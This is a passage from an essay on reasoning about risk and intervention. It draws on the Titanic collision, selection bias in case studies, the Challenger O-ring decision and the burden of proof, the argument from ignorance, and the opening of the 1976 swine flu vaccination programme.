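The same night also included an intervention that probably did harm. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry reconstructed the collision in its *Account of Ship's Journey across the Atlantic*. Shortly before 11.40 p.m. a lookout rang the gong three times and telephoned the bridge to report an iceberg right ahead. William Murdoch, the officer on watch, ordered the helm "hard-a-starboard", which by the convention of the time swung the bow to the left. He also ordered the engines full astern and closed the watertight doors. The bow swung clear, but the iceberg scraped along the ship's right-hand side. Tests with the Olympic showed that a ship at that speed took about 37 seconds and 466 yards to turn as far as the Titanic did. The inquiry concluded that the lookouts had seen the iceberg at about 500 yards.

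In the *Testimony of Edward Wilding*, Wilding, a naval architect at Harland and Wolff, surprised the inquiry by saying he was "quite sure" the ship would have survived if it had struck the ice head-on. The ship could float with any two adjoining compartments flooded. He estimated that a head-on collision would have crumpled 80 to 100 feet of the bow and stopped the ship before the damage reached the second bulkhead. Because the stop would have taken three to five seconds, he expected the rest of the hull to come under heavy pressure rather than take a sharp blow, so the rivets further back would have held. The actual contact was so light that many people scarcely noticed it, but it let water into five spaces at the front of the ship. Once those filled, water rose above the bulkheads and spilled from each compartment into the next.

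Wilding thought a head-on collision would have killed the off-duty firemen in their quarters in the bow, where two watches were living. Mersey doubted that the passengers would have escaped lightly, and suggested that the shock would have thrown everyone out of bed. Wilding replied that a car travelling at 22 miles an hour can stop within 100 feet without throwing anyone out of the front. He also cited the Arizona, a large steamer that had run head-on into an iceberg at speed about 34 years earlier and reached port.

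Wilding worked for the builders, who had an interest in showing their ship was strong, but later calculations mostly support him. The crushed steel has to absorb the ship's energy of motion, ½Mv² for mass M and speed v. The researcher Samuel Halpern calculated from a crush of 80 feet that the ship would have stopped in 3.7 seconds, with a peak deceleration of about two-fifths of the acceleration of a falling object. An analysis in Encyclopedia Titanica builds on his work by varying the most doubtful assumption, the strength of the hull. It corrects Wilding on the deaths, finding that wreckage driven backwards would have lengthened the damage to about 107 feet, past the second bulkhead, and killed third-class passengers as well as crew.

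With three compartments open, the ship would still have floated. If the hull had been only half as strong as Wilding assumed, four compartments would have flooded, and the ship might just have stayed afloat. A much stronger hull could have been worse because the ship would have stopped more abruptly. Above about one and a half times the assumed strength, the boilers might have broken loose, making the ship's survival doubtful. The ship would therefore probably have floated under a wide range of assumptions, though not all of them.

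Murdoch's decision to turn was reasonable despite the outcome. Suppose a head-on collision would certainly have killed 200 people (an invented figure), while a failed turn would have killed the 1,490 who died. Turning would then have had the lower expected number of deaths unless the chance of such a disaster was above 200/1,490, or about 13%. Murdoch had good reason to think the chance was far lower, because the turn might have missed the ice altogether and few glancing blows would open five compartments.

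### "Always", "usually" and "in cases like this one"

Someone who says "remember the Titanic" is usually answering a general claim, and the force of the answer depends on how strong that claim is. Take the view that people should leave things alone when a danger is uncertain. It comes in three strengths:

- Leaving things alone is *always* better than intervening.
- Leaving things alone is *usually* better than intervening.
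- Leaving things alone is better *in cases like this one*.

One good counterexample refutes the claim that waiting is always better than intervening. If extra lifeboats with trained crews would have saved several hundred people at little cost, then intervening is sometimes better, however many precautions prove needless elsewhere. Counterexamples also refute universal claims in favor of intervening. Murdoch's turn refutes the claim that evasive action is always safer than holding course, and the Eastland refutes the claim that more lifeboats always make a ship safer.

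One disaster does not refute the "usually" claim. If "usually" means "more than half the time", the claim allows 49 exceptions in every 100 cases, and a critic would have to show that at least half of cases are exceptions. The third claim is narrower, so a single case can count heavily against it, but only if that case really is like the one under discussion. Few people who urge caution about intervening ever said "always", so critics who cite one disaster have often refuted a claim their opponents did not make.

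*In Praise of Passivity*, by the philosopher Michael Huemer (2012), makes a serious general case that political actors would often be wisest to stop trying to solve society's problems. Huemer compares voters, activists and political leaders to medieval doctors, who had simple theories about a complicated body and mostly gave remedies that were useless or harmful. Huemer argues that society is complicated too, and that even experts predict it badly. He makes an exception for the most simple and uncontroversial political claims, and his argument allows policies whose benefits fairly clearly and significantly outweigh their costs.

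In a long extract that the economist Bryan Caplan posted on Econlib, Huemer gives four reasons for rejecting the reply that an educated guess should do slightly more good than harm on average. First, laws are certain to do some harm, because they restrict freedom, make the people whom the state punishes suffer, and require taxes. Second, the state needs a clear justification for coercing people. Third, the state is responsible for harm that its laws do in a way that it is not responsible for harm it merely fails to prevent. Huemer gives the example of a stranger who snatches a pill from a woman about to swallow it at a bus stop. The stranger should be very certain that the pill is dangerous, because she may need it for her heart. Fourth, a policy made in great ignorance is much more likely to do harm than good.

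The first reason is a reminder to include C, the cost of the intervention, in the action threshold. The second and third are reasons to require a safety margin, so that the expected benefit must be well above the cost. Only the fourth is a claim about how interventions usually turn out, and the general argument depends heavily on it.

One reader of Caplan's post asked whether the argument would stop governments from protecting property. Huemer could answer that a law against theft rests on the sort of simple claim he exempts. Another reader, David Khoo, objected that not having a law also does harm, which is more spread out and harder to see, and that Huemer never shows this harm is smaller. Khoo also asked how anyone so ignorant about policy could know that policies tend to do harm. Part of the answer is that a person who knows nothing about watches can still predict that poking one with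 a screwdriver will probably not improve it. But a working watch has little room for improvement, unlike the situation of a town below a cracked dam. A third reader noted that uncertainty comes in degrees, so people need a rule for how much is too much, which a threshold provides.

Huemer's advice to be passive is also harder to follow than it sounds. Caplan argues that it does not justify the status quo, because governments already intervene constantly. Being passive would then mean repealing many existing laws, but repeal would also change a complicated system that nobody fully understands.

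The argument is most persuasive for elaborate policies whose effects depend on how millions of people respond, and weakest where the mechanism is simple and physical, as with a lifeboat that keeps people out of freezing water. The Titanic does not refute it, because Huemer says "often" and allows exceptions. Examples of harmful interventions, such as Huemer's example of the doctors who drained George Washington's blood to treat an infection, do not establish it either. Judging how interventions usually turn out requires a large number of cases.

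### How far one case moves an estimate

Suppose 10 of 100 dams of a certain design have failed. If a 101st dam is added to the record because it fails too, the failure rate rises from 10% to 10.9%. If the record had been 1,000 failures in 10,000 dams, one more failed dam would raise the rate only to 10.01%. Front-page coverage of the latest failure does not make it count as more than one. It should change a decision based on that record only if the rate that would justify action lies between the old rate and the new one.

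One case makes a bigger difference to a record without any failures. Adding the Titanic to White Star's roughly 2,200 earlier crossings gives one catastrophe in about 2,200, more than twice the threshold of 1 in 5,000 in the invented example about extra lifeboats. This does not establish that the boats were worth buying, because even if the true risk had been only 1 in 10,000, there would have been about a 20% chance of at least one catastrophe in that many crossings. Anyone who uses this record has also picked White Star because it lost the Titanic, and has stopped counting on the night the ship sank. Both choices make the risk look higher than it was.

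Advocates choose their examples in a similar way. Suppose one of them opposes a certain kind of intervention, looks through 1,000 past cases for one that ended in disaster, and presents it to the public. If each case independently has a probability f of ending in disaster, the chance of finding at least one is

**1 − (1 − f)^1000**

This probability is about 63% when f is 0.1%, 99.996% when f is 1%, and even closer to 100% when f is 10%. An advocate who looks hard enough will almost certainly find a disaster whether the intervention fails once in a hundred times or once in ten. Listeners can therefore learn almost nothing from the example about which of those two rates is the real one, although the two may call for opposite decisions.

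The result would be very different if someone had picked one case at random and it had turned out to be a disaster. The table starts with a listener who considers the three rates equally likely, and shows what that listener should believe after each kind of evidence:

| True failure rate | Before any evidence | After an advocate finds a disaster among 1,000 cases | After one case picked at random is a disaster |
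|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 24% | 1% |
| 1% | 33% | 38% | 9% |
| 10% | 33% | 38% | 90% |

The same disaster, with the same deaths and photographs, could appear in both columns. The columns differ only in how the listener came to hear about it.

A search for a disaster can be more informative when it finds nothing than when it succeeds. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no disaster in 1,000 cases would be about 1 in 23,000, so finding none would nearly rule that rate out. Advocates have little reason to report such searches. An opponent can search the same 1,000 cases for one in which the intervention saved many lives. Listeners who hear both stories still know very little about the failure rate, even though both are true.

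### Cases chosen by their outcome

Political scientists call this problem selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome the researcher wants to explain. In an example from Game Theory 101's *Selecting on the Dependent Variable*, a researcher who studied only people who had died would find that nearly all of them drank water, and might conclude that water kills.

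Serious researchers make subtler versions of the mistake. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all had rapid economic growth and tight control over workers, so many scholars inferred that controlling labour helped growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes points out that studying only successful countries shows what they have in common, but not whether slow-growing countries have it too.

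She therefore scored a much larger group of developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with their growth from 1960 to 1982. The scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but only 7% in the larger group, where growth tended to be slightly slower as repression increased. Geddes does not regard this as a final refutation, because comparing only two variables could hide a real effect. But slow-growing countries had repressed their workers just as often, so the original observation was no evidence that repression helped.

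Geddes ran a similar test on the sociologist Theda Skocpol's claim that defeats in war or other foreign threats had contributed to virtually all revolutionary crises. Skocpol had concentrated on the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and had used a few contrasting cases for other parts of her theory. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions Skocpol's theory required. She found eight serious military defeats, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years.

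The same gap weakens many lessons from the Titanic. In *Blunders that led to `Titanic' deaths*, the political scientist Iain McLean says that disasters often involve regulatory failure, and describes a research project that began with the Aberfan disaster of 1966 and then turned to others, starting with the Titanic. Such work can show in detail how regulation fails, but not how much a regulatory failure raises the chance of a disaster, because that also depends on the cases in which rules were outdated and nothing went wrong. The Olympic, for example, had been crossing the Atlantic under the same lifeboat rule since June 1911.

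A set of cases can also be biased when nobody chose them. Survivorship bias arises when the available cases are the ones that lasted, and whatever is under study affected their chances of lasting. The political scientists David Waldner and Benjamin Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even a data set covering every existing country can have this problem. Wilding's precedent, the Arizona, may have it too. People knew that the Arizona had hit an iceberg because it came home. Before wireless, a ship that hit one and sank with everyone aboard would have gone missing without explanation. The Arizona proves that a large steamer could survive such a collision, but we can't tell from the known survivors what share of ships did.

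Geddes still sees a use for studies of cases chosen by their outcome. They are ideal for working out in detail how something happens, and they suggest causes that nobody had considered. Other studies then have to test those suggestions on a wider set of cases.

### When one case carries weight

The simplest example is a failure that experts had called impossible, or nearly so. Suppose engineers calculate that a type of dam has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and the council is 99% confident in their calculation. It assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that they overlooked something and the real chance is 1 in 100. Then one such dam fails. A failure is 10,000 times more likely if the calculation is wrong, so the council should now be about 99% confident that it is wrong. Even if a critic had searched 1,000 dams to find that failure, the council should still be about 91% confident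 of an error. Searching makes a failure much weaker evidence about whether a rate is 1% or 10%, but the failure is still strong evidence against a rate of one in a million.

A single case can also reveal a mechanism that people had missed. The Titanic's designers had calculated the effect of flooding each pair of adjoining compartments. The collision showed that a light scrape along the side could flood five at once. Other builders did not need to know how often this happened before checking their own ships for the same weakness, because water would behave the same way in any hull with similar compartments. Chalmers was wrong to say that the sinking held no lessons, though he was right that one extraordinary event is little evidence of how often such events occur.

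A case picked at random deserves weight for the reason shown in the table, but one case is a very small sample. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn that serious problems are likely when researchers choose only a few cases completely at random. A random success is also much weaker evidence than a random disaster. If the case in the table had gone well, the listener's belief in a 10% failure rate would have fallen only from 33% to 31%.

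The most common good reason to attend to a single case is that its causes closely match those of the new one. Suppose a dam fails after a wet autumn. If another town's dam has the same design, builder and kind of rock underneath, that town's council should sharply raise its estimate of the risk. If an earthquake destroyed the first dam and the town has no earthquakes, the estimate should barely change. The estimate should depend on whether the cause of the first failure is also present in the second place. The number of deaths, and how well people remember them, have no bearing on that.

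A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new one to estimate its probability, and choosing that set can be difficult. For the Titanic it could have been White Star's crossings, all Atlantic liners, or every ship that had struck ice, and each would have given a different risk. *Insights and Pitfalls* finds that scholars who argue about selection bias often disagree about which comparison is appropriate. The comparison they choose affects whether they see any bias.

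### Historical analogies in policy

Governments face this problem whenever they compare a crisis with an earlier one. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) argues that leaders use historical parallels to work out what kind of situation they are in and what might happen next, and not only to justify decisions they have already made, as some observers suspect. Drawing on interviews and declassified documents, Khong concludes that analogies with the Korean War, the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 can account for American choices in Vietnam. The first two made intervention look necessary, and the third made it look hopeless. If Khong is right, a bad analogy can lead to a bad decision.

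The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a way to test historical analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to Brookings (2016), their work still dominated discussion of history and policy three decades later. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the method. Officials first list what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody offers an analogy, the officials write down how the two situations are alike and how they differ. May advised further discussion if they could not find at least three likenesses and three differences. They should also put odds on the outcomes they expect and ask what new evidence would change their minds.

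Neustadt and May's leading success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy and his advisers used few analogies and examined them closely. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but a comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to strike at once. That analogy concerned the moral character of a surprise attack, so its value did not depend on whether the two attacks would have had similar results.

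There is little evidence that the method works, and that evidence has the weakness Geddes describes. Neustadt and May drew on a set of "horror stories" of leaders misreading history, and on a crisis that ended well. Other leaders may have examined their analogies just as carefully and still failed. Donato accepts that it would be simplistic to credit the careful use of history with ending the missile crisis. But the method takes little effort, and it makes people state which features of the old case they are relying on.

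The councillor who wants to lower the reservoir because of the Titanic could compare the two cases. Both dangers are rare and severe, experts had recommended a change in both cases, and the dam's safety rules may be as outdated as the lifeboat table was. The cases also differ in important ways, since the townspeople can leave if the dam starts to give way, engineers can inspect it every week, and lowering the water would harm farms. The comparison gives the council good reason to check when anyone last revised the rules and whether people could get out in time.

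## The Challenger launch and the burden of proof

The engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger relied largely on one earlier flight. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas leaked past a seal in each of the shuttle's two booster rockets after several unusually cold days in Florida. A year later the forecast was colder still. The engineers advised waiting, but their managers overruled them. On 28 January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The night before, the engineers and managers had disagreed about the seals and also about what to do when neither side could prove its case.

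### The night of 27 January

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings, the second a backup to the first. When the rocket ignited, pressure widened the gap in the joint, and the rings had to fill it within a fraction of a second, which was harder when the rubber was cold and stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the side of the rocket.

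The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening from testimony. Forecasters expected a low of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9.38 a.m. On a conference call with NASA managers, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the rings' calculated temperature on the January 1985 flight, the coldest so far. Boisjoly described the jet-black grease that leaking gas had left between the rings on that flight. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. When someone else pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had leaked at 75°F, Boisjoly answered that it had leaked much less.

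George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought the data did not change the existing case for flying. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their objections again. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Nobody told the NASA officials who had the final say that there had been a dispute, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

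Lund told the commission that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff were looking for a way to show that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly remembered it the same way. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the six joints of this kind on the two boosters held in the cold, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

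Other participants disagreed that the burden of proof had shifted. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Its formal finding about proof concerned a separate dispute over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, had said it could not assure NASA that the ice was harmless, and the commission thought NASA seemed to want proof that it was dangerous. Hardy's statement suggests that a plain "no" from Thiokol about the seals would still have stopped the launch, so the official rule had not changed. But Lund, whose opinion carried great weight in Thiokol's answer, had come to act as if the rule had changed.

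### What waiting would have cost

In their first call that evening, Thiokol's staff had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. NASA had already put off the launch once that day because of crosswinds. Hardy later said that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept a higher risk "for a few hours of schedule" (quoted in *Representation and Misrepresentation* by Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002).

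Mulloy thought Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule. With a limit of 53°F, he said, "we may not be able to launch until next April". NASA was also trying to work up to 24 flights a year. In its own 1986 inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology examined the pressure this schedule created.

Mulloy was right to count every launch a rule would delay against it, but he probably greatly overestimated the delays. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F, so the limit would not have stopped any of them, including the three in January or February.

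The action threshold for postponing the launch depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day's postponement costs $1 million, that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of $3 billion, and that a warmer day would remove 85% of the risk. The threshold is then 1 / (0.85 × 3,000), or about 0.04%. If the postponement lasted until April and cost $300 million, the threshold would be nearly 12%. Nobody on the call compared a probability of disaster with the threshold for either delay.

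### The flights without damage

NASA and Thiokol had better evidence about temperature than either of them used. Ships recovered the boosters after nearly every flight, and engineers inspected the joints. The flight records in *Case study*, a chapter of a university statistics textbook, can be grouped like this:

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage to these seals |
|---|---|---|
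| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

The seven damaged flights launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, temperatures spread over most of the range. The warmest of them had about as much damage as some of the coldest. The pattern appears only when the sixteen undamaged flights are added, all of which launched at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

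The Rogers Commission found that the managers had compared only flights with damage, which is the same mistake as studying only countries that grew quickly. It also found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis that would have revealed the link with cold. In *Challenger*, a set of teaching notes on the case, Cherry asks how people would have read the plot of damaged flights if the one at 75°F had had one damaged ring instead of two. The plot would then have shown damage falling as the temperature rose, and people might have reached the right answer for a poor reason.

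In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the 23 flights to estimate the danger of launching at 31°F, the temperature forecast for the joints. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how a probability changes with another quantity, and combined the result with estimates of how often damage to the first ring would lead to a failure of the whole joint. They estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% probability of catastrophic failure, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

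The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) sets out a very similar calculation step by step. Let t be the temperature of the joint in °F and p the probability that hot gas erodes the first ring in any one joint. For the leak-test pressure that NASA was using by then, the fitted curve is

**ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t**

This gives a probability of erosion of about 1% at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle. On earlier flights, gas had also leaked past 7 of the 24 eroded rings, and in 2 of 7 such cases it had eroded the backup ring as well. Multiplying 95% by these two fractions gives about an 8% chance per joint that the backup ring would erode at 31°F.

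The last step is the chance that an eroded backup ring fails completely. No backup ring had ever failed, so flight records could not supply that number, and engineers had to judge it. If it was 10%, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints was about 5%. If it was 30%, the chance was about 13%, and if it was 60%, about 25%. (This treats the six joints as independent.)

The 95% estimate for the first ring is also uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 50% to nearly 100%, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this extrapolation "enormous" and treat it as the central difficulty. For a short delay, however, precision hardly matters, because even a 1% chance of disaster is about 25 times the threshold for waiting a day. A manager who expected to wait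 until April would have needed a much better estimate.

The statisticians also had an advantage over everyone on the call, because by 1989 they knew which seal had failed and that temperature was the variable to study. Launch temperature was only one item on the list of possible causes that Boisjoly drew up in September 1985.

### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, a writer on the display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation in *Visual Explanations* (1997). None of their thirteen charts showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. Tufte drew the missing graph, which showed damage rising steeply as the temperature fell, and argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing it.

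Robison and colleagues, who include Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's graph. They had O-ring temperatures for only two flights, those at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985 and never received them. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough, because the engineers also had to work out how long the boosters had stood in the cold. Robison and colleagues add that the graph mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and combines all kinds of damage into one score, although the engineers were worried about gas getting past the rings.

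Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but Tufte's figures support the central point. Tufte counted 92% of the temperatures as missing from the charts, which leaves two flights out of 24. A quick graph of air temperatures might even have misled people, because the air was at 64°F when the January 1985 flight took off, and the worst case of leakage would have appeared at a mild temperature. The missing data also casts doubt on the introduction by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, reprinted by Cherry, which describes a plot of all seven damaged flights as important to the discussion that night. The engineers had temperatures for only two flights, so they more likely argued over those.

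The engineers' defenders concede that two flights are a weak basis for a trend, but the engineers also had a physical explanation. In early 1985 Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates apart, roughly as a joint opens at launch. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Other tests were more reassuring. The seals had held in four ground firings with the rings at 47 to 50°F, and Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, though not in a real joint.

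The evidence was therefore mixed, and engineers could honestly say only that the risk was higher than usual by an unknown amount. That justified waiting a day, although it was far from proof that the boosters would fail. The reversal depended on treating the lack of proof as a reason to launch.

### What a failed search shows

John Locke named the argument from ignorance in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He described it as a way of silencing opponents by demanding that they either accept a proof or produce a better one. Locke objected that another person is not shown to be right "because I know not a better". His objection applies well to the telephone conference, where Mulloy had a case for flying and Thiokol's managers gave way when they could not produce a conclusive case against it.

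Later textbooks used the name for a slightly different mistake, taking a lack of proof for one side as proof of the other. The philosopher Douglas Walton argued in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) that such inferences are often reasonable. He thought they depend on a premise, usually unstated, that if the claim were true, we would know it by now. This premise is very plausible for a railway timetable that lists every stop. A traveller who doesn't find a town in it can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, but can conclude much less after reading only half of it.

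Walton's premise can be stated as a probability. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a danger is real, and let d be the chance that a search would find it if it were. Suppose too that the search never reports a danger that isn't there. If the danger is real, the search misses it with probability 1 − d. If it is not real, the search always finds nothing. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the danger is real after an unsuccessful search is

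**p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

Suppose a town's engineers think there is a 20% chance that its dam has a dangerous crack, and an inspection finds nothing.

| Share of dangerous cracks that the inspection would catch | Chance of a crack after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 18.4% |
| 0% | 20% |

"We looked and found nothing" is true in every row, but it is almost conclusive in the first row and is no evidence of safety in the last. Reporting "no evidence of danger" is therefore of little use unless the speaker also says how good the search was.

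Repeating a poor search helps only if each attempt has its own chance of success. Twenty-two independent inspections that each catch 10% of cracks would together catch about 90%. But if the crack is below the waterline and the inspectors only look above it, repeating the inspection will not find it.

Challenger's managers had a record of this second kind. Mulloy mentioned 24 successful flights, but none had been colder than 53°F, so they were very weak evidence about a failure that occurs only near freezing. Feynman similarly criticized NASA for relaxing about seal damage because it had flown with the damage on earlier flights and "got away with it last time". He compared this to Russian roulette. Suppose a player thinks a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to have one round in its six chambers. Surviving one pull of the trigger lowers the chance that it is loaded only from 50% to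 about 45%.

The formula also shows that failing to find evidence of a danger can be evidence that the danger is absent. Before a search, the probability of the danger is the average of its probabilities after finding evidence and after finding none, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding evidence would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore strictly true only of searches that could not have found anything, though it is a fair warning against relying on weak ones.

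The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn developed this account in *A Bayesian Approach to the Argument from Ignorance* (2004) and tested whether ordinary people reason this way. Volunteers read short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another that a drug has side effects, or that it has none. The speaker cites either one experiment or fifty, and the listener starts with either a weak or a strong opinion. The volunteers then rated how convinced the listener should be.

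They gave the argument from ignorance some weight. Fifty experiments without side effects persuaded them more than a single experiment did, and the listener's earlier opinion also mattered. They found positive arguments somewhat stronger than negative ones, and that judgment is often right. In the dam example, finding one crack would make the danger certain, while no imperfect inspection could rule it out.

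The experiment supports the view that people respond sensibly to the amount of evidence when they are told how much there is. It provides less evidence about whether they can judge for themselves how good a search was, which was the difficulty on the night before the launch. NASA's managers had a long list of tests and flights, and they needed to ask how many of those could have exposed a seal that fails at 31°F.

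### The same mistake in reverse

The fallacy can support caution as easily as boldness. The lack of proof that the launch was safe would have been good evidence of danger only if engineers would probably have had that proof by the evening of 27 January had the launch been safe. But nobody had tested a complete joint at 31°F, so even a perfectly sound design would have lacked proof.

The ice on the launch pad shows the difference between lacking proof of safety and being in danger. A Rockwell vice-president thought the ice was unlikely to cause serious damage, but told investigators, "I could not prove that it wouldn't happen." The Rogers Commission determined that the ice had not caused the accident, but still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. These findings are consistent, since a risk can be too high to accept even if the harm doesn't occur.

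Lund told investigators that Thiokol's engineers "were concerned with the unknown". Their recommendation to wait never depended on the claim that the boosters would fail, so they could make it while thinking that the launch would probably succeed. Even on the 13% estimate, the launch had an 87% chance of avoiding this kind of failure.

### Burden of proof as a rule for deciding

A burden of proof determines which side loses if neither proves its claim. It is often mentioned alongside the argument from ignorance, but it has a different purpose. When a court acquits a defendant for lack of proof, it decides what to do, and the judge may still suspect that the defendant is guilty. Hahn and Oaksford make this distinction in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* (2007). Courts must make practical decisions, so they need a standard that the evidence either meets or fails to meet.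 People who are only trying to work out what is true can adjust their confidence without such a standard.

A burden of proof is a rule for action, so we can justify it by how bad each of the two possible errors would be. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an ordinary civil case over money, the two errors are about equally bad, so the standard is close to 50%.

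The same reasoning applies to a launch. Suppose NASA had openly adopted the rule Lund felt he was under, postponing only if engineers were 95% certain of disaster. With the invented figures above, that rule would make sense only if the postponement cost at least 2.4 billion dollars, about four-fifths as much as losing the shuttle and its crew. No one at NASA thought a delay would cost anywhere near that much. When a delay costs little and the possible loss is enormous, those who want to go ahead should have to show that the risk is low, as NASA's normal reviews required.

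If NASA had demanded proof that nothing could go wrong, no shuttle would ever have flown. Strong precautionary rules face the same objection when they do not say how much proof is enough. The problem arises even on a mild day, since a launch at 60°F carried an estimated 2% chance of disaster from these seals alone. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly at any temperature until someone had found and fixed the fault. NASA had rejected that course in August 1985, when it would have meant a delay of about two years. The engineers felt unable to reopen the question in January, so they argued for a temperature limit.

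Where the burden of proof lies also affects how much evidence people collect. Thiokol's engineers had asked for tests of the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas, but nobody approved them. Because flights could continue without the tests, managers had little reason to pay for them. If NASA had required proof that the joint would seal at the freezing temperature forecast, anyone who wanted to launch would have had to test it first.

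## The 1976 swine flu vaccinations

In the last three months of 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a strain of influenza that never spread. The vaccine probably gave several hundred of them Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Health officials saw going ahead with the vaccinations as the cautious choice, unlike Challenger's engineers, who thought caution meant postponing the launch. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the health officials' decision from files and interviews, at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977.

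### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976, Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, held about 19,000 people, roughly a third of them new recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). Many fell ill, and one who refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that four of the men, including the one who died, had swine flu.

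The virus had apparently spread from person to person, and nobody had reported such spread on this scale since the 1920s. Few people under 50 had any immunity to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts believed that such a change led to a pandemic. It was related to the 1918 flu virus, which had killed about half a million Americans, many of them healthy young adults.

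Investigators identified 13 sick soldiers, and blood tests showed that the virus had infected many more, about 230 according to *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*. But other evidence was reassuring. Investigators found no spread among people elsewhere in New Jersey, at other Army camps or abroad.

CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these numbers at the meeting. Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's virology laboratory, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that nobody there equated the virus with the 1918 virus.

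The danger grew as the news moved up the government. CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote an option memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director, James Lynn, that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. Lynn attached Sencer's memo to a briefing paper for President Ford, *Swine Influenza Program Meeting* (1976). It set out four options:

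| Option | What the government would do | New federal money |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Leave vaccination to companies, states and individuals | – |
| Minimum response | Buy vaccine for 58 million people in federal programmes and encourage others to get it | Up to $40 million |
| Government programme | Vaccinate everyone through state health departments | $190 million |
| Combined approach | Buy vaccine for everyone, for states and private doctors to give | $134 million |

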